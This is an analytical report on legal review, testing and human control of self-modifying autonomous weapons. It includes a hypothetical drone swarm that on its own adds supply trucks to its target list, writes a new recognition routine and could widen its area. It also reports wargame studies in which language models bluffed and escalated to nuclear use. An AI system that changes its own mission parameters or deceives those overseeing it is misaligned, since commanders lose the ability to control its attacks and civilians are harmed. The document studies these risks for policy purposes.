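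Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 had far greater strategic importance and involved much less autonomy. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 small drones close to the runways in trucks. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) says the operation destroyed dozens of warplanes, but American officials told Reuters in the week of the attack that about 20 aircraft had been hit and about ten destroyed. Some of the aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

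People made all the strategic target decisions in this attack. Ukraine's leaders chose to attack bombers, and they chose the bases and the date after a year and a half of preparation. Pilots flew the drones by remote control. According to the SBU, software took over when a drone lost its signal, but it followed a route that people had planned. A weapon's degree of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to its target's strategic importance, because a remotely piloted drone can wreck part of a nuclear force, while an autonomous Harpy can hit a radar that the enemy was about to retire.

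### The radar that also watches for missiles

In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar station near Armavir in southern Russia. The station is used to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear forces, so the strike worried people well beyond Ukraine.

Presumably a person chose that target. But a drone like the Harpy could select the same one if its library contained the station's signal and its search area included the site. The effect would be strategic, but the decision would be tactical under the definition used here, because people had chosen radars as the type of target and the drone only picked which one to attack.

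Changing the definition to call every decision with large consequences strategic would make it hard to use. An engineer can check whether an object belongs to a listed category and lies inside a marked area, but nobody can write a similar check for whether a decision might alarm Moscow, because that depends on what the Russian leadership believes at the time.

A better remedy is to put the station on the no-strike list. The German reservation fits this case well. The radar may be a lawful target, particularly if it also guides air defences, but governments may still not want it attacked. However, the list only helps if somebody has thought of that radar beforehand and the weapon cannot edit the list.

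### When the trucks join the list

The system controlling the twenty drones makes a strategic decision when it adds "supply trucks" to the target list. Nobody has studied the trucks as a category, checked who drives them or ranked them against the other targets. In the American targeting process, the system has gone back from the fifth phase to the second, proposed a new category of target and approved it itself.

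The system made a rule that applies to every supply truck in the area for the rest of the mission. An officer might argue that the order to disable the air defences implied the trucks, since good subordinates work out what their commander would want when the radio is dead, and the doctrine allows for targets of opportunity. A captain who comes across a truck with missiles visible on the back might reasonably attack it, but the captain would be deciding only about that truck, after looking at it.

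The commander could have kept the strategic decision by listing "trucks carrying missiles" as targets at the start. The drones would then have had to make a tactical decision, though a hard one, because a tarpaulin hides the cargo.

The system's earlier change, the new recognition routine, is harder to classify. One drone mistaking one crane for a launcher would be an ordinary tactical error, but all twenty drones now make the same mistake with every such crane. The routine did not change the target list, yet its effect is the same as adding cranes to it. An inspector who compared only the lists from before and after the mission would find nothing wrong.

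The distinction between tactical and strategic target decisions works well for a Harpy because its target library stays the same throughout the flight. A weapon that rewrites its recognition software can shift the boundary between them by changing what it recognizes as a target, without making anything that looks like a strategic decision.

### When software proposes and a person approves

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to people. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other data on one map, suggests targets and helps match them with weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

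Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps, using Maven in exercises, could do the targeting work with about 20 people that had taken around 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets stays the same, each person now handles a hundred times as many. Some of the lost work was only copying coordinates from one program into another, but some of those 2,000 people were also in a position to notice that a building was a school.

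In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person before approving an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer and may not be typical.

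These officers approved single targets, but many small approvals can add up to a strategy that no one chose. For example, a commander might rank ammunition stores above tanks. The software might find nine out of ten tanks, because they have a distinctive shape, but only two out of ten stores, because they look like barns. The staff would then work through a queue made up almost entirely of tanks. After a month, the campaign would have become one against tanks, even though the commander had approved every strike and never changed the priorities.

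Time pressure makes this worse. An officer with 200 proposals waiting will probably approve the next tank as a target without stopping to ask why there are so few ammunition stores on the screen.

Large language models, which produce text on request, could have a similar influence at higher levels, where staff write assessments and draft options for a government. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) starts from this concern. A leader who keeps the final decision may still choose from three options that a model has written.

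### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested what such models would recommend by running wargames in which the models controlled invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The models tested are now several generations old.

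Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each game, the players led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

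In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose its real one, from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved, and the models used this secrecy to bluff. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its moves at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved.

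At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models could choose from eight forms of concession but never chose any. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

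Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained under one set of conditions may not be under another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause, but the results still give testers reason to test models under varied conditions.

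The numbers for all-out war need correcting because they include accidents, which Payne built into the games to represent technical failures and misunderstandings. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming up to three steps more severe than the player intended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents of this kind, after it had chosen a less severe move. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the totals for each model include the 46 accidents in the 21 games. This is a fair criticism of the table above, because accidents only ever made moves more severe. But the players made roughly 650 moves, so accidents account for about 7% of them, and the models chose the rest.

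The scoring rules seem a bigger problem. In each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory immediately, and no ending was good for both sides. The models may have made no concessions because these rules rewarded escalation, rather than because they would refuse to compromise in a real crisis.

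*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found some support for this. The researchers gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model to find out.

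Another possible cause is the text the models were trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models trained on these texts will naturally lean toward escalation. They also argue that such games can't predict how people would fight, because they provide data only about language models and not about human leaders, who still make the decisions in a nuclear war. This is a convincing objection to headlines about the next world war, but it is weaker when the question is what advice a model would give those leaders.

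Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoided some of these problems by asking separate questions instead of playing games. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

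Fewer than 2% of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. When the models were advising North Korea, 31% of the answers contained a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and the study had no neutral standard for calling it bias.

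A good part of the gap between less than 2% and Payne's 95% could arise because the two figures measure different things. Payne's is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 moves by the two players. If each move had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. The scoring rules, the accidents and the different models could explain much of the rest.

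The benchmark's most useful result is that all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. DeepSeek did this for 42% of them. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

A staff officer who asks only once would never see the other four answers. This matters for any system that helps to decide whether to widen a war, nuclear or not, and asking the same question repeatedly is an easy way to detect the problem. The benchmark is limited because its questions are all multiple choice and in English, and it has no human answers for comparison. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or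 attach conditions.

None of these experiments involved a drone, so it would be rash to infer from them that a targeting system would add supply trucks to its list. If League and Dawson are right about objectives, however, weapons are a particular concern, because nobody launches twenty armed drones without giving them a fixed goal, whereas diplomats can sometimes do without one.

### Who may begin or widen the use of force

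The law on whether a state may use force is separate from IHL, which governs how it fights. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force against another in self-defence after an armed attack, or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Charter doesn't specify who within the state must make that decision, so it depends on national law. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, and presidents have often ordered attacks without a declaration. In Germany, parliament must normally approve armed missions abroad.

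Governments delegate part of this authority through rules of engagement, which are orders on when forces may shoot. A ship's captain may return fire without calling the capital, and many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. These powers cover defence against an attack already under way. They do not allow anyone to start a war or extend one to another country.

In the twenty-drone case, adding trucks to the target list would widen the attacks within an existing war, and in most armies the commander or somebody above the commander would have to approve that. But suppose the missiles came from a launcher just across the border, in a third country. If the system extended its permitted area by five kilometres to reach the launcher, it would attack a state that had not been a party to the war. It would have made a decision that belongs to a government, and in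 some countries to parliament, by changing a few coordinates in a file. How people can prevent the weapon from altering such mission parameters is a question of human control.

States have made their clearest promises to keep humans in control when it comes to nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

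In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Read strictly, the 2022 promise would also cover software that assesses whether an attack is coming or drafts options for a president. Human control over that software would be harder to verify than control over the launch order, because an assessment passes through many computers before anyone reads it.

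All of these are political statements rather than treaty obligations, and they concern a state's own nuclear weapons. They do not stop a conventional drone from choosing an early-warning radar as a target from a list of signals. If the drone disabled the radar, the country that launched it could still have kept its promise, but its opponent would have to decide what to do with its own missiles without being able to see whether any were on their way.

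## Legal review and testing of a weapon that changes after approval

Governments are supposed to conduct a legal review of a new weapon to find out whether the law allows its use. For most states, this duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also contains the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The review takes place before the weapon goes into service, but a self-programming weapon can change afterwards.

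### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that designs a drone should therefore start reviewing it at the concept stage and review it again before it enters service. A state that buys the finished drone abroad must do its own review rather than simply rely on the seller's. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts Article 36 among the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

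According to the ICRC, the duty to review "new" weapons covers weapons of all types, the doctrine and rules of engagement for using them, products that an army buys off the shelf, and old weapons that a state is acquiring for the first time. The ICRC's guide to reviews also includes existing weapons if a modification alters their function, as a different warhead usually does. The removal of the modem from Russia's V2U drone in 2025 is a less obvious example. Without the modem, nobody could steer or recall the drone after launch, so a careful reviewer would treat the result as a modified weapon even though the change added no explosive or targeting code.

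Each state chooses its own reviewers, usually military lawyers advised by engineers and doctors. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not, although the United States has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974. Researchers can usually name no more than about twenty states that carry out reviews regularly. The true number may be higher, because states do not have to publish their reviews. The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that no international body checks whether states comply and that there is no agreed standard for a review. The ICRC (2019) has published a non-binding list of 16 properties to consider when a weapon uses AI.

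SIPRI (2015), a Swedish peace research institute, holds that states must review autonomous weapons like any others. Reviewers of a rifle mainly check whether a treaty bans it, whether its bullets cause needless suffering, and whether it hits what the soldier aims at. The soldier is responsible for distinguishing military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's work, so its reviewers also need to know whether the software can tell a missile launcher from a crane. *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, argues for a wider review of this kind, which includes the rules on targeting.

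### How an approval can go out of date

The argument that a self-programming weapon can outgrow its approval has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers approve a weapon on the basis of how they expect it to behave in normal use.
2. The behaviour of an autonomous weapon depends on its software, including what that software recognises as a target.
3. A self-programming weapon can change this software after the review and use the result without a person's approval.
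4. Some of these changes affect behaviour that the reviewers relied on.
5. The state may therefore use a weapon whose lawfulness nobody has determined.

The legal review of a drone that rewrites its own recognition software should consider whether the drone could later mistake a crane for a launcher. A defender of such weapons could object that reviewers do not have to foresee every abuse. Commentary reproduced by the ICRC explains that when somebody uses a precise weapon against civilians, the law prohibits that use, not the weapon. But the drone's mistake would not be abuse, because it would result from software changes that the drone made as its designers intended.

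The fourth premise is true of only some changes. For example, a drone whose flight controller adjusts to a chipped propeller still attacks the same targets as before. The conclusion must therefore keep the word "may", and a state needs a way to tell harmless changes from the rest.

The ICRC (2026) goes further. IHL already prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC considers this prohibition particularly relevant to opaque autonomous weapons, for example where machine learning changes how a weapon functions after activation and the user can no longer understand or predict it. Such a weapon would fail its first review, so there would be no approval for later changes to invalidate. This position is convincing for a weapon with no limits on what it learns or which data it learns from, but less so if the designers can show that the learning stays within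 narrow limits.

### Approving the learning, the limits or each change

Reviewers could approve the drone together with its method of changing itself, so that later changes count as part of the approved weapon's normal behaviour. This may work for the flight controller, since engineers can calculate beforehand how far its settings can move and whether the drone will stay stable. It works badly for recognition, because what a model learns depends on what its camera records. Two identical drones could label the same truck differently after one spent a week over a snowy valley and the other over a valley full of combine harvesters. Reviewers could still estimate the learning process's failure rate by running it a few thousand times on varied recordings and counting how often it produces a dangerous model, but the rate would apply only to the kinds of situation in the recordings.

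Another option is to approve a range of changes in advance, within limits that a program can check and the weapon cannot edit. For example, the weapon could be allowed to remove categories from its target list but not add any. It could also be allowed to raise the cut-off score but not lower it, which means fewer attacks as long as the model itself stays the same. A rule that no parameter may move by more than 1% is weaker, because tiny shifts in millions of parameters can together change how the model labels an object. Requiring a minimum score on a set of test pictures is better, but it protects only against mistakes that those pictures can reveal.

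The Geneva negotiators lean toward repeating the legal review when a weapon is modified. Under the draft in the *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, states should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. A separate clause covers changes to mission parameters. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for the word "significant" to be deleted because it invites permissive interpretations. The deletion would have a limited effect, since the duty would still cover only changes with an impact on targeting or effects. A new map colour would need no review with or without the word, but a state could no longer claim that a change to its recognition software was too small to count.

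If a self-programming weapon has to wait for people to review every significant change, it no longer programs itself in any way that matters. Otherwise, the review comes after the first attacks with the changed weapon. That may be acceptable for a change that could do little harm in the meantime, such as a way of climbing that uses less energy. But a late review is hard to reconcile with Article 36 if the change affects what the drone attacks, because the state is supposed to answer the legal question before it adopts the weapon.

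### 2,995 trials

Most of the evidence in such a review comes from tests. Suppose an army wants to show that its drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, the testers need enough trials to push this probability down to 5%:

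0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Here, "95% confidence" means that a drone with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. If the drone fails once, the testers need 4,742 trials in total to support the same claim.

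| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 20 test flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 4 years |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If twenty drones each examine 500 civilian vehicles, they make 10,000 decisions and would get about ten wrong.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten videos of ten trucks contain thousands of frames, but if the model recognises a truck in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, so the videos are closer to ten trials than to thousands. Ten successful trials can only rule out a failure rate above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

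Changing the recognition model invalidates the result, because the 2,995 trials tested the earlier version. A system that rewrote the model every night would need another 2,995 trials each time, or 89,850 over 30 nights, which is more than any army could fly.

Testers can reuse their stored pictures even when a change to the weapon invalidates the earlier result. A computer can run 2,995 pictures through a new model in minutes, and the test is valid if the pictures resemble what the drone will meet and the model did not learn from them. Repeated use gradually makes the test less reliable, because the version that scores best may have done so partly by luck, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

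Earlier flight tests still count if the change cannot affect the function they tested. New battery software, for instance, should not affect image recognition. Engineers can check this by showing the drone the same pictures before and after the change and comparing the labels it gives them. They should run the check on the drone's own computer, because battery software that uses too much computing time could make the recognition software skip frames.

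Simulation counts as evidence when testers have compared the simulator with real flights and found that it predicts them well. It can show whether a drone stays inside its permitted area in a strong wind, but it is much less useful for testing whether the drone recognises objects disguised in new ways. The Geneva draft lists realistic simulations among the ways to test a weapon. Stop Killer Robots replied that simulation can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, and that more complex ones cannot be tested reliably in this way. The warning is sound, but whether a system is deterministic does not settle whether simulation can test it reliably. A recognition model with fixed parameters is deterministic, because it always gives the same picture the same label, but it can still mislabel a truck under a tarpaulin.

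### The new routine for disguised launchers

In the twenty-drone case, the system tested its routine for steel legs and warm rears only on the recordings in its memory. Suppose those recordings showed 40 different civilian vehicles and the routine mistook none of them for a target. Even if the vehicles were a fair sample, that result could only rule out a false-alarm rate above 7%, which would be a poor basis for approving a weapon.

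The test's main weakness is that its sample may contain no truck-mounted cranes. If one civilian vehicle in 100 is such a crane, a random sample of 40 civilian vehicles will contain none 67% of the time, and a routine that attacks every crane would then pass. The sample would need 299 vehicles to have a 95% chance of including at least one crane.

The army's earlier tests would not help much, because they covered the old model and not the new routine. The army could test the new routine on the old pictures, but only if it had recorded heat as well as visible light. It might not have, because nobody knew that the temperature of a truck's rear would matter until the system wrote its routine.

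An army could have loaded the drones with a test library that the system could neither edit nor learn from, including heat images of cranes, fire engines, concrete pumps and other vehicles that lower stabilizing legs. Any routine that marked one of these vehicles as a launcher would not be installed. This test would have caught the error about cranes and would cost little, but it would not catch mistakes about vehicles missing from the library.

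The reviewers could set a stricter limit by letting the system add a new routine only as a second check, so that a drone attacks only when both the old model and the new routine recognise a launcher. The drones would make fewer mistakes. But the old model doesn't recognise disguised launchers, so the drones would never attack one, even though the new routine was meant to find them.

The Geneva draft would call for a new review after a change like this, because the change alters how the weapon identifies targets. The draft does not explain how a state could carry out that review while jamming blocks contact with the drones.

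### Directive 3000.09

The United States has published an unusually detailed policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

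The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Before fielding, the officials approving it must verify that a legal review is complete, that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

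Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and all semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives an example of how unclear "specific target groups" is. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

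The exemption would also let a drone rewrite its flight software every night without a senior review, as long as a pilot chose the targets. The department would still have to test it and review its legality, because the duty of legal review expressly covers modifications.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. In the twenty-drone case, supply trucks would be a new target set and the recognition routine a new algorithm. The routine is harder to judge, because officials might have approved a system that adapts to disguises, and adapting to a new disguise would then fall within that approval. How much a weapon may change without a new senior review therefore depends on how broadly officials worded the first approval.

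The directive separately requires appropriate testing of "any further changes" after the first operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. If the testing reveals a new operating state, the department's testing chief can order further tests of it. A Congressional Research Service summary gives machine learning as an example of a change that triggers retesting. The directive does not mention machine learning, but its wording is broad enough to include it. The rule seems to work only if someone knows about the change and has time to test it. Nobody can comply with it if a drone alters its parameters in flight and then destroys itself.

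The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, partly so that unintended behaviour can't persist for long. The text doesn't specify who or what does the reprogramming, though it was presumably written with engineers in mind. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a statutory text in AGORA, requires the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

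### The American rules in 2026

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, 90 days to update it and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide.

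The memorandum's one rule on software changes requires the armed forces to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not, for example, send an unannounced update to a fleet of drones. The rule doesn't explicitly cover systems that modify themselves, although the same reasoning would apply. The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The armed forces could not monitor or correct a drone that changed its targeting software while out of contact, so it would not meet this requirement until contact resumed.

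CSIS wants the update to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises people, so an army might review its drones but never the program at headquarters that chooses their targets. If that program counted as a weapon, it would need its own review, and a change to how it ranks targets could require a new one even if the drones had not changed.

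A less prominent rule may have more effect on AI-written code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat code from an AI model as unverified and record the models and significant datasets they used. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. If this applied to code that a weapon writes in the field, it would rule out most of the changes in the twenty-drone case. But the instruction is written for development teams. It also refers to code, scripts and tests, so a recognition model that changes its parameters without writing code might fall outside it.

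Meanwhile, the department wants faster approvals. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews within 10 days of the necessary information arriving. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also issue interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy followed in November.

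Ten days may be enough for a jammer that another service has already tested. It would be a problem for a weapon that keeps changing, if reviewers assumed each new version was the same system until someone proved otherwise. Someone would have to test the new version to learn whether the changes were material, and the memo discourages that kind of repeated work.

### Medical scans and aircraft

For several years, civil regulators have dealt with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve planned changes to a device when it approves the device. Congress wrote this power into law in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks.

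For software that marks possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new make of scanner. The manufacturer could release the new version without returning to the FDA, provided that it finds at least as many strokes as the old one in scans not used to train it. Using the software to find tumours as well would be a new purpose and would need a new application. A plan can also provide for automatic updates.

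An army could write a similar plan for a drone. Recognising launchers in fog would be like the new scanner, and attacking supply trucks would be like looking for tumours. But a drone's mistakes would be harder to find. Doctors examine the same scans and later learn which patients had strokes, so they have a good chance of noticing a faulty update. After a drone attack, there may be nobody at the site to report that the drone mistook a crane for a launcher.

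The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that learn beforehand and stay fixed in operation. It excludes online learning, so a manufacturer could not use it to show that an aircraft is safe with a model that keeps learning in the air. The exclusion is not a ban, and EASA may extend the guidance later. Neither agency's rules apply to weapons.

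An army could combine the two approaches by keeping the recognition model unchanged during each flight and updating it between flights under a plan that reviewers had approved. In the twenty-drone case, the drone that filmed the disguised launcher would carry its recording back to base. Engineers would retrain the model overnight, test it on cranes and fire engines, and load it onto the fleet in the morning. The disguised launchers would keep firing until then, and a commander whose troops were under attack might not be willing to wait.

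## Human control over a weapon that can change itself

A commander who cannot wait for an overnight update has to decide how much the drones may reprogram themselves while nobody can reach them. People can control each attack, the mission parameters (the limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks) or the software, but controlling one of these does not guarantee control over the other two.

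### The attack, the mission and the software

Suppose an officer has to approve every attack. Her screen shows a vehicle in a box labelled "launcher, 0.93", and she can reject the attack. But the software chose which vehicle to show her and wrote the label. If it changed its recognition routine overnight, the box would look the same. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals used to be wrong and she noticed half of the mistakes, so five wrong attacks went ahead. If the new routine gets 40 out of 100 wrong and she still notices half, 20 go ahead.

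Suppose a commander fixes the mission parameters and confines the drones to one valley. A drone can stay within every limit and still attack a crane there because its new, self-written routine has labelled the crane as a launcher.

Even if engineers tested the software thoroughly and blocked any change to it, an officer could still swap two digits of a coordinate and send the drones to look for launchers over a town. If the approved software includes a function for editing the target list, the engineers have approved a way of changing the mission without approving any particular change.

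In a self-programming weapon, control over the software matters most, since the software also draws the officer's box and reads the commander's list.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Requiring a person to approve each attack gives human control only if that person is prepared to disagree with the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine too readily automation bias.

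Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on Scout AI's test, and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course for drone operators could therefore leave them with just enough knowledge to make them overconfident in the machine. However, the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

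*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested something closer to a real targeting decision. Participants playing drone operators saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which of the two an unmarked image showed. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

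These participants deferred to the machine even though they had committed to their own judgement before seeing the machine's, a safeguard often suggested for operators. They had seen the images only briefly, though, so they had little reason to trust their memory. An officer with a clear video of a crane might be slower to defer.

Trained soldiers have trusted a weapon system that misidentified its target. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British inquiry, Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If this battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have corrected the classification as the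 aircraft's path changed.

When a weapon can change itself, its operators have more difficulty knowing when to distrust it. Over several months, an operator may learn that the software mistakes fuel tankers for launchers in snow, but after a rewrite the software may stop making that mistake and start making a different one. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at the Geneva talks wanted the text to require new training whenever the AI in a weapon changes. If a drone rewrote itself every night, its operators would need new training every day. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the Group of Governmental Experts that met in Geneva, calls for states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but doesn't suggest how.

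### The clause on mission parameters

One clause in the Geneva texts directly concerns weapons that change themselves. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The clause went through several versions in 2026.

| Version | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
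| 18 December 2025 | Box III, 7C | The system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention |
| 7 July 2026 | 36(c) | Only a human can change the target and mission parameters |
| Chair's suggestions, discussed in the week of 31 August | 38(c) | No modification "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human" |
| 3 September | 37(d) | The Chair uses the word "material" |
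| Adopted, dated 4 September | 36(d) | Türkiye records its own reading of the clause |

The July entry paraphrases Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the campaign group's statement to the meeting. The wording of the next entry comes from an Israeli speech in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. In the same debate, Denmark welcomed the deletion of "while active in an operational context". Without those words, the clause could also cover changes a system makes between missions, such as a nightly rewrite of its code in the hangar.

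The adopted wording is harder to establish. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was still not public on 6 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, now lists the final report among the meeting's documents. The evidence for what happened to this clause comes from earlier drafts, delegations' statements and automatic transcripts, which the UN says are not official records. None of these sources quotes 36(d) in full, and even its number is inferred only from the order of the paragraphs and from what Türkiye said about it. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the adopted version includes "material" or the reference to machine learning.

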